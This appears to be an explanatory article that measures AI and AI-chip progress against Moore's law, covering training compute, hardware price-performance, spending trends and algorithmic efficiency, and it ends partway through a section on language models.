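# Measuring the pace of AI and robotics progress against Moore's law

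## Moore's law and how rates of progress are expressed

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and the wiring between them. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, described the trend in 1965, when the most economical chips held about 50 components. Large processors today hold tens of billions of transistors.

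Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things which normally take human intelligence, such as writing, programming or recognising what is in a photograph. People often say that AI, and the robots it controls, improve faster than Moore's law. For example, Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reported in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year, according to an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI. People make this comparison because chips are the best-known case of steady exponential progress, and AI runs on them. *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, an article in the Spanish technology publication Xataka, defends the comparison on the grounds that AI developers depend heavily on better chips to build and run their systems. People were making similar comparisons long before the current wave of AI. In the trade newsletter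 Microprocessor Report, Tom Halfhill complained in 2004 that people were applying Moore's law to disk storage, digital cameras and even the business fortunes of Netscape, a software company. He attributed the law's appeal to optimism, because it described something that got twice as good on a regular schedule.

### What Moore observed

Moore's (1965) original argument, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was about cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because the cost of the silicon and its package is spread over more of them. But larger circuits are more likely to contain a flaw that ruins the whole chip, so beyond some size the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each one. Moore plotted this number over time and found that it had roughly doubled every year.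 He expected it to grow from about 50 in 1965 to 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965, and to 65,000 in 1975.

Moore extrapolated a long way from very little data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. His figures also do not quite agree, since ten doublings of 50 make 51,200, not 65,000. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he said that he had noticed the trend while writing the article, and that precision hardly mattered for his point, which was that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap.

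The forecast for 1975 was nonetheless about right. In that year's *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source. The component count of the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959, or 16 doublings in 16 years. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, meaning designs that left less of the surface idle. He thought this source was nearly used up and could add at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that growth would slow to "a doubling every two years, rather than every year" by the end of the decade.

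Moore predicted the new rate correctly, but for the wrong reason. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, explains that Moore expected a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to deliver the last gains from clever design. Background radiation disturbed these chips and they failed as memories, so the slowdown came almost at once instead of by 1980. Mollick also noticed that Moore measured different quantities in his two papers. In 1965 he tracked the cheapest size of chip. In 1975 he tracked the most complex chips on sale, and he left the years 1965 to 1968 blank because no product then came close to the possible limit. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another, each fitted to the industry of its time.

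Moore's law later held steady partly because companies aimed to meet it. Moore said in a 1997 interview that firms knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, and so put in the effort to do so. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) similarly describes the law as a coordination device for an industry whose technology made repeated doublings plausible for a long time.

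### Transistors, speed and cost

Strictly, Moore's law refers to growth in the number of transistors per chip. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* reports that this number rose from 2,308 in a 1971 processor to 58.2 billion in a 2021 processor, doubling every 2.03 years. In everyday use, the term also covers chip speed and the amount of computing a dollar buys, which have changed at different rates.

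For decades speed followed the transistor count closely, because smaller transistors also switched faster, a relationship called Dennard scaling. The Soft Machines blog post *Moore's Law, past and future* dates the end of this scaling to the mid-2000s, when chips could no longer shed the extra heat. Transistor counts kept rising, but raw speed rose much more slowly. Speed can also improve without more transistors. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which ran 20 million instructions a second in 1989 and 41 million in 1991 with the same transistor count.

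Many people know Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months". The Wikipedia article *Moore's law* traces the figure to David House of Intel, who was talking about chip performance, while Halfhill says people split the difference between Moore's figures of 12 and 24 months. The choice of doubling period matters a great deal over decades. Halfhill started from 50 transistors in 1965 and projected each version to 2004. Doubling every 12 months gave 27.4 trillion transistors, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. Intel's Pentium M of that year had 170 million, so the 24-month version came closest.

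Computing per dollar is the measure closest to Moore's original concern. Intel's *Press Kit* still includes cost in its definition, a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". This is usually measured as price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible paths to very advanced AI, estimates that computing per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades, slightly faster than the transistor count. For AI, it is usually more useful than the transistor count, because developers who need more computing than one chip supplies can buy more chips, and price then limits how many.

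### Growth factors and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same number every year. That number is its growth factor, usually written g. A savings account that pays 5% annual interest has a growth factor of 1.05. Because each year's growth builds on earlier growth, an exponential curve on an ordinary scale looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to read. On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed number instead of adding a fixed amount. Each step on Moore's 1965 graph was a doubling. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means faster growth.

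A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year is gᵗ times its starting size after t years, so it has doubled when gᵗ = 2. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives t × ln g = ln 2, so t = ln 2 / ln g. In months, the doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln g, or about 8.32 / ln g. Conversely, a doubling time of d months means an annual growth factor of 2 to the power 12/d.

Moore's law has a doubling time of d = 24 months, so the annual growth factor g is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Transistor counts therefore grow by about 41% a year. The rate is less than 50% because the second year's growth applies to a number that is already larger, and 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. Other common rates convert as follows.

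| Growth factor per year | Increase per year | Doubling time | Total growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 41% | 24 months | 32 times |
| 1.5 | 50% | 20.5 months | 58 times |
| 1.59 | 59% | 18 months | about 100 times |
| 2 | 100% | 12 months | about 1,000 times |
| 2.5 | 150% | 9.1 months | about 9,500 times |
| 3 | 200% | 7.6 months | about 59,000 times |
| 4 | 300% | 6 months | about 1 million times |

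Even careful writers make mistakes when converting between annual growth rates and doubling times. The Soft Machines post equates growth of 50% a year with a doubling every two years, but a quantity growing 50% a year doubles in under 21 months. Over two decades, it increases 3,300-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a quantity that doubles every two years. Mollick reports that the density of memory chips improved by 31% a year, "or a doubling around every 26 months". These two figures agree only if the 31% is a continuous rate, one that compounds at every instant. A doubling every 26 months is equivalent to year-over-year growth of 38%.

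Rates of decline can be expressed as halving times. A price that falls 13-fold a year, for example, halves about every 3.2 months. Some researchers instead count doublings per year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* uses a Moore-like baseline of 0.5 doublings a year and compares it with an older estimate for AI algorithms of one doubling every 16 months, or 0.75 a year.

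Statements such as "twice as fast as Moore's law" are ambiguous because two rates can be compared in more than one way. *From AGI to ASI* says that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen threefold a year, and calls this about twice the rate of Moore's law. "Twice" comes from dividing 3 by 1.5, the paper's figure for yearly growth in computing per dollar. Comparing doubling times instead, 20.5 months against 7.6, makes the algorithms 2.7 times as fast. After ten years at these rates, computing per dollar would have grown 58-fold and the efficiency of the algorithms 59,000-fold, about a thousand times as much. All three comparisons are arithmetically correct, but a reader told only "twice" could not infer the ten-year difference.

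### Inputs and outputs

A model is the program at the core of an AI system, a large network of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by feeding it examples and adjusting the numbers to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training or inference. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, and the frontier is the best result that any system has achieved by a given date.

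Some of these measurements describe AI's inputs and others its outputs. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, names compute, data and algorithms as inputs. These depend in turn on chips, money and researchers. The outputs are what systems can do, such as passing an exam or repairing a piece of software. The transistor count is an input. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out that the number of transistors matters to computer users only through its effect on speed and cost.

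Training compute can grow faster than Moore's law even without better technology. Henshall reports that an early neural network, the Perceptron Mark I of 1957, took about 700,000 operations to train, and that GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, took an estimated 21 septillion (21 followed by 24 zeros). That is about 65 doublings in 66 years, twice the pace of Moore's law. Henshall attributes the growth to chips that made compute cheaper and, from around 2010, to much higher spending by developers. If training compute grows fourfold a year while a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the remaining factor of about 2.7 has to come from elsewhere, chiefly larger budgets. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates for Epoch AI that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That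 figure also reflects both better chips and larger orders.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write that many measures of AI are increasing faster than Moore's law. Their examples include an input, training compute, which doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, and an output, the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete, which doubles about every seven months. From the seven-month doubling they derive that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year" and will be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct, since doubling every seven months means growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. The conclusion about capability is weaker, because the underlying data record how long the tasks take a skilled person, and a system that moves from one-hour to three-hour tasks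 has not obviously become three times as capable in general. O'Neill and colleagues add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

The claim "AI is improving faster than Moore's law" can refer to company budgets, prices or the length of a programming task, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. It is also unclear whether rates in such different units can be compared at all.

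### Hardware and software in one model

An early attempt to connect the inputs with the outputs came from Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, thought that people arguing about the future of AI were relying on models of progress that they never spelled out. Existing benchmarks did not help much, because they scored systems at one moment and did not try to explain how the field had got there or where it was going. He proposed treating hardware as an explicit variable, and described four ways in which it interacts with software:

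- Faster hardware lets the same algorithm perform better, for example by training a larger network on more data in a reasonable time.
- Better software lets researchers use more hardware at once, by splitting the work between many machines.
- Either one can make a system faster at a task without making it better at the task.
- Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, so they find better algorithms sooner.

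Brundage also wanted to count human effort. He argued that, other things being equal, a result represents more progress if it took less human tuning, citing a DeepMind program that learned a wide range of Atari games without being adjusted for each one. He thought the model should also include the people who invent algorithms, perhaps measured in years of research adjusted for quality. Because an algorithm may do much better on the world's largest computer cluster than on a home computer, he preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural.

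Brundage's paper offers no fitted equation or forecast. The closest it comes to a number is Grace's earlier finding that, in several fields, better algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much to performance as better hardware. *From AGI to ASI*, a decade later, puts growth at 1.5 times a year for computing per dollar and about 3 times a year for algorithms. Together these give 4.5 times a year, a doubling every five and a half months, before any increase in spending. It warns that the uncertainties also multiply, so the true total could be much larger or smaller. Brundage's last link is another reason for caution in projecting this total forward. If researchers find better algorithms partly because faster chips let them run more experiments, the threefold rate may not hold if chip progress slows.

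## How fast chips and the computing used for AI are growing

The chips that now train and run AI models grew out of the industry's response to the end of Dennard scaling.

### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes in a second. Transistors draw power when they switch, and all of that power ends up as heat. For one transistor the power is roughly

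P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what follows if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of k and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance also falls by k, and the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power therefore changes by 1/k × 1/k² × k, which comes to 1/k². Its area shrinks by k² as well. A square millimetre of silicon then holds k² times as many transistors, each running k times faster, and gives off no more heat than before.

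This stopped working because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which it turns on. By the mid-2000s, leakage was wasting a large part of a chip's power, and supply voltages stopped falling at around one volt. If transistors shrink by a factor of k and run k times faster at a fixed voltage, each draws as much power as before, but k² times as many fit in the same area. With the usual k of about 1.4 per generation, the heat from each square millimetre would double every generation. To avoid this, chip makers gave up most of the extra speed. The fastest desktop processors ran at almost 4 billion steps a second in 2004 and run at about 6 billion now.

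Companies used the additional transistors to build chips that do many calculations at once. This helps only when a program's work splits into independent pieces, as it does for neural networks but not for much ordinary software. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can work out each entry of the result separately. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed to colour millions of pixels at once for video games, already did this kind of arithmetic. AlexNet's developers trained it on two gaming GPUs in 2012. Nvidia, the largest GPU maker, then redesigned its GPUs for AI, and Google and Amazon developed their own AI chips. Neural networks also tolerate rounding, so designers could use less circuitry by using shorter, less precise numbers.

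AI chips have improved because transistors got smaller and because designers specialised the chips for AI. A transistor count doesn't measure the gains from specialisation, but price-performance reflects much of them.

### What a dollar of AI chips buys

The most direct current measurement comes from Epoch AI, which estimated the price-performance of the AI chips that companies bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. A chip that sells in large numbers therefore counts for more than a better one that few people buy.

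Performance here means the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision does not raise a chip's measured performance.

A dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 to 1.4 years. Moore's law, at 41% a year, lies inside that interval, so on this evidence AI chips are improving somewhat faster than Moore's law or about as fast.

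The growth was also uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more per dollar than those bought in 2024. Three years of data with a single jump are weak evidence for a growth rate, and the first and last quarters alone imply only about 40% a year. However, a comparison over roughly nine years also gives 49% a year. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, but it is about 200 times as powerful, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective.

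Epoch AI lists several reasons to treat the figure with care:

- Peak speed comes from the specification sheet. What a chip achieves in practice depends on its memory, its connections to other chips and its software, and can be far lower.
- Most AI chips have no list price, so the researchers estimated one from reported deals and executives' statements. Apart from the H100 line, Nvidia's mainstay before Blackwell, each chip keeps a single price throughout, and later discounts do not show up.
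- Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out, so the estimate counts what the chips cost them to procure. Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit margin. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look better than they would to an outside buyer.

Average price-performance depends heavily on which chips get most of the spending and how they are priced. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about two and a half times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but it accounted for under 3% of spending, while Nvidia's two main Blackwell chips accounted for nearly 80%. If Nvidia cut its margin, the average would jump even if the technology stayed the same.

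Prices can also rise. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that the spot price for renting AI chips has risen more than 40% from a low in February, and that Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell GPUs, about twice the spot price. These are rental prices, while Epoch AI tracks purchase prices, and its data end before the increase. Still, a developer renting chips in 2026 may be getting less compute per dollar than at the start of the year, even though the chips are no worse.

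An earlier study of the same trend found a slowdown. Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, tested the common assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at its usual pace, using the theoretical performance of GPUs and a collection of PassMark benchmark results. Over the previous couple of decades, computing had taken about four years to become ten times cheaper, but on her two measures it was now taking about twelve. Annual growth in computing per dollar had dropped from 78% to 21%. Epoch AI's 49% falls between the two and would make computing ten times cheaper in a little under six years.

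Grace called her result tentative. Her sources conflicted, and computing in 2017 looked cheaper than past trends would have predicted, which would be odd if progress had slowed. She suspected that she was comparing performance figures in incompatible units. Her numbers also describe hardware in general, whereas Epoch AI's describe chips that companies designed and bought for AI. Together, the two studies show that chip improvement can be faster or slower than Moore's law depending on the chips and years chosen, but they do not prove that progress slowed and then recovered.

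### How much compute goes into training

Most claims that AI outpaces Moore's law concern a different quantity, training compute. The best-known early figure is from OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, in which Amodei and Hernandez (2018) estimated the number of operations used in the largest training runs between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in 2017. That number grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or 11.5-fold growth a year. They noted that doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

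The 2019 edition of the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, built on this work. It reported that the compute used to produce AI results had doubled about every two years before 2012, in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months since. Press coverage turned this into the general claim that AI was outpacing Moore's law, although the figure measures only compute, which is an input to AI.

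The 3.4-month doubling did not last. AlexNet needed only two gaming GPUs, and much of the growth over the next five years came from researchers learning to use hundreds or thousands of chips at once, which could raise compute quickly but only for a while. If the trend had held until March 2023, the largest training run would have used several thousand times as much compute as GPT-4 is thought to have used.

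Sevilla and colleagues (2022), some of whom later founded Epoch AI, repeated the exercise with 123 systems from seven decades in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to Moore's law. After 2010, it doubled about every six months. This confirmed the break that the Stanford report had described, but growth after the break was much slower than OpenAI had found, at about fourfold a year instead of more than elevenfold.

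Later data have supported the lower figure. Epoch AI extended the analysis and found growth of four to five times a year in all four groups it examined: all notable models, frontier models, the top language models and the largest models within leading companies. On its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), Epoch AI currently estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four to six times). At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase has been about 10,000-fold. As a rough check, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 of 2025 used about 500 septillion operations, some 24 times as many as GPT-4 had used 28 months earlier. That is just under fourfold a year, at the low end of the range.

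### Better chips or bigger budgets

The fivefold yearly growth comes partly from larger budgets and partly from cheaper computing. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Dividing 5 by 3.5 leaves growth of about 1.4-fold a year for everything that makes computing cheaper, which is almost exactly the pace of Moore's law.

Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles about 2.3 times a year. Bigger budgets account for 1.8 of those doublings and cheaper computing for about 0.5, the same rate as Moore's law. Nearly four-fifths of the growth therefore comes from higher spending, so the fivefold figure overstates how fast the hardware is improving.

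The remainder of 1.4, the yearly factor left for cheaper computing, is uncertain. It would be 1.1 if training compute grew four times a year and 1.7 if it grew six times, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval. The cost estimates are uncertain as well. An earlier study by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI found that compute had grown 4.4 times a year across notable models since 2010. Dividing this growth in compute by the growth in cost would leave a factor of 1.8 for cheaper computing, though the two figures cover different years and models. Even then, spending would account for about 60% of the doublings in compute.

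Not all of the money goes on chips. Fattorini and colleagues spread the purchase price of the hardware over the time a developer uses it, then added the cost of energy and staff. AI chips and staff were the largest items for models such as GPT-4, while other server parts made up 15–22% of the total, the links between machines 9–13% and energy 2–6%. The remainder of 1.4 therefore also reflects changes in salaries and networking equipment prices, so its closeness to the 1.49 that Epoch AI measured for chips alone is partly a coincidence.

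Developers turn larger budgets into compute by using more chips at once and running them for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the number of chips in a training cluster has probably been the most important driver of compute growth since 2018. Longer runs also count as spending here, because the cluster cannot train another model during that time.

The same split is possible for the whole market. Total quarterly spending on the 24 chips in Epoch AI's price-performance study rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales figures.

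| Quantity | Total growth | From spending | From cheaper computing | Spending's share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute, per year | 5 times | 3.5 times | 1.4 times | 78% |
| Performance of AI chips sold per quarter, early 2023 to late 2025 | 40 times | 16 times | 2.5 times | 75% |
| Performance of AI chips sold per quarter, early 2024 to late 2025 | 6.6 times | 2.7 times | 2.5 times | 52% |

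Over the seven quarters in the bottom row, the arrival of Blackwell made better chips contribute almost as much to growth as higher spending did, which is a reason not to dismiss hardware. But the period was chosen to include that jump. Before it, price-performance barely improved and almost all the growth came from spending.

### How long spending can keep growing

Growth of 3.5 times a year cannot go on for long. Fattorini and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If the largest run costs $1 billion that year and costs keep growing 3.5-fold annually, the largest run would cost about $43 billion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2033. The richest companies could conceivably pay $43 billion, but $1.8 trillion is about the size of a large country's whole economy. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, which is consistent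 with these figures, but costs could not keep growing at this rate for much longer after that.

The five largest cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, supply much of the computing that AI developers use, and they are already showing signs of financial strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to build more. Their capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is growth of about 1.6 times a year, less than half the rate for training costs. Training costs can grow faster than the industry's budgets for a while by taking a larger share of them.

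The compute used for the largest training runs can still grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. However, that room is shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. If the compute of the largest run grows fivefold a year and the stock threefold, and runs do not get longer, the run's share of the stock doubles every 16 months. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, also makes the point that once developers cannot lengthen their training runs any further, compute can outgrow the world's supply only by taking a larger fraction of it.

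AI companies also have to fund this growth in computing. Epoch AI's *Publications* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. So far, Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that the company's compute spending fell from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, as revenue rose 30-fold. But revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, and Anthropic is paying higher prices for scarce computing, so some of the extra money buys no extra compute.

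If spending on training grew only as fast as the cloud companies' recent capital budgets, training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, no faster than Moore's law. Software that needs less compute for the same result could still keep AI improving, but that trend is measured separately.

### Total computing power and the capacity to serve agents

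The supply of AI computing is growing more slowly than frontier training compute, though still much faster than Moore's law. By You's estimate, the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next chips, called Rubin, but recorded no sales of them in the quarter that ended in July.

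Shipments can also rise very fast from one quarter to the next. Epoch AI reported that Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, and the total computing power shipped doubled. Most of that increase came from shipping more chips, since the average chip was only about 1.2 times as powerful.

All of these figures rely on peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how much useful work a chip does when it runs a finished model. This matters increasingly because of agents, AI systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks by themselves. An agent keeps a long record of its task, and the chip has to read that record from memory each time it writes a new piece of text. The limit is often how much memory the chip has and how quickly it can read it, and faster arithmetic improves neither.

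Epoch AI therefore built an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once. The index assumes a model with a stored context of 262,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that processes about 1,000 new tokens per request. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, on this measure, the capacity of all AI chips sold to date rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak computing power in 8-bit operations rose 2.6-fold. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold figure, well above 2.6.

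Blackwell chips explain most of the gap. By mid-2026 they made up about half of the world's peak AI computing power but 73% of its estimated capacity to serve agents. A GB300 can serve eight times as many requests as the older H200, although its advantage in peak speed is much smaller. Chip designers improved memory, the links between chips and the handling of low-precision numbers, and a count of operations doesn't fully capture these improvements.

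The 4.6-fold figure is an estimate of potential, however, because the index doesn't account for how mature the software is or how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch AI checked its estimate against Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted throughput. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The move from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. The next one, to the first Rubin system, should bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip.

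## How much less computing the same AI result needs each year

Chips and budgets determine how many operations a developer can run, while better software reduces how many a given result takes. Researchers call this software progress algorithmic efficiency and measure it by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The name is a little narrow because most studies also count gains from better training data.

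To measure gains in algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a performance level, such as a benchmark score, and list the systems that reached it, with the date and training compute of each. They keep only the systems that used less compute than any before them and fit an exponential curve to those. If the compute needed to reach the chosen level halves every year, algorithmic efficiency has an annual growth factor of 2, compared with 1.41 for Moore's law.

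Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, explained why it helps to hold performance fixed and compare the compute needed to reach it. Compute has the same unit for every task, but performance scores come in different units, and equal gains can mean very different things. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy removes nearly all the remaining errors, while going from 89% to 94% removes fewer than half.

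### Older kinds of software

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, had already compared gains from algorithms with gains from hardware in logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, industrial optimisation and machine learning. Where she could, she subtracted the improvement due to faster hardware from the total. She found that gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as those from hardware, a figure Brundage later cited.

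The rates varied widely between domains. Some programs for mixed-integer optimisation, which finds the best plan when certain quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware. Solvers for satisfiability problems, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, improved by only 5–15% a year in competitions. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, roughly half of it from faster computers.

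Grace advised readers to treat many of these figures as optimistic, because people tend to write about problems on which progress has been fast. That caution also applies to the optimisation result. Hernandez and Brown extended it and found a doubling every 13 months over 21 years, but the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells optimisation software, had designed the benchmark and done the original analysis.

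*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct test, in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran satisfiability solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better chips.

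### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown applied the method to neural networks. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of pictures. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures in the training set and the number of passes through the set.

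By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same result. Algorithmic efficiency had doubled every 16 months, which is about 1.7-fold growth a year. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations in each pass.

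The factor of 44 depends on some small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast the later networks learn, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

The choice of performance level affected the measured pace much less than the choice of task did. At the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, efficiency doubled every 17 months. In machine translation, the compute needed for a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

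Hernandez and Brown thought their method understated progress. It measures progress only after some system first reaches the chosen level, so it leaves out the advance that made AlexNet possible. Scaling up earlier methods to AlexNet's accuracy might have taken enormous amounts of compute, but nobody tried it.

### Effective compute

If a better algorithm does with one operation what used to take three, a developer who also has ten times as many operations can get a result that would once have taken 30 times the compute. Researchers call this product effective compute:

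effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018, for a combined gain of 7.5 million-fold. That is about 23 doublings, of which better algorithms contributed about 4.6. They described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper, because it applies a gain measured on one image task to the largest projects in every field.

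*From AGI to ASI* does a similar calculation for recent years. It multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing per dollar, 3 for algorithms and 2.5 for spending. The product is 11.25, which it rounds down to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year. On these figures, algorithms account for about 45% of the doublings in effective compute.

This arithmetic is valid only if the efficiency gain is the same at every scale of training. Projecting the product forward also requires efficiency to keep growing at its old rate if compute stops growing. Researchers dispute both assumptions.

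### Language models

For language models, the simple method yields too few record holders for a trend line, because few early models reached a level that later developers also reported. Ho and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by how well each language model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

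They started from a known formula, or scaling law, for how a model's error shrinks as developers scale it up:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that remains however large the model gets, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each word of text counts for more every year, at a steady exponential rate, and estimated the rates that best fit the data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so adding the growth rates of "effective" parameters and "effective" text gives the growth rate of effective compute from better algorithms alone.

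One study found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Even the slowest rate in that range is faster than Moore's law.

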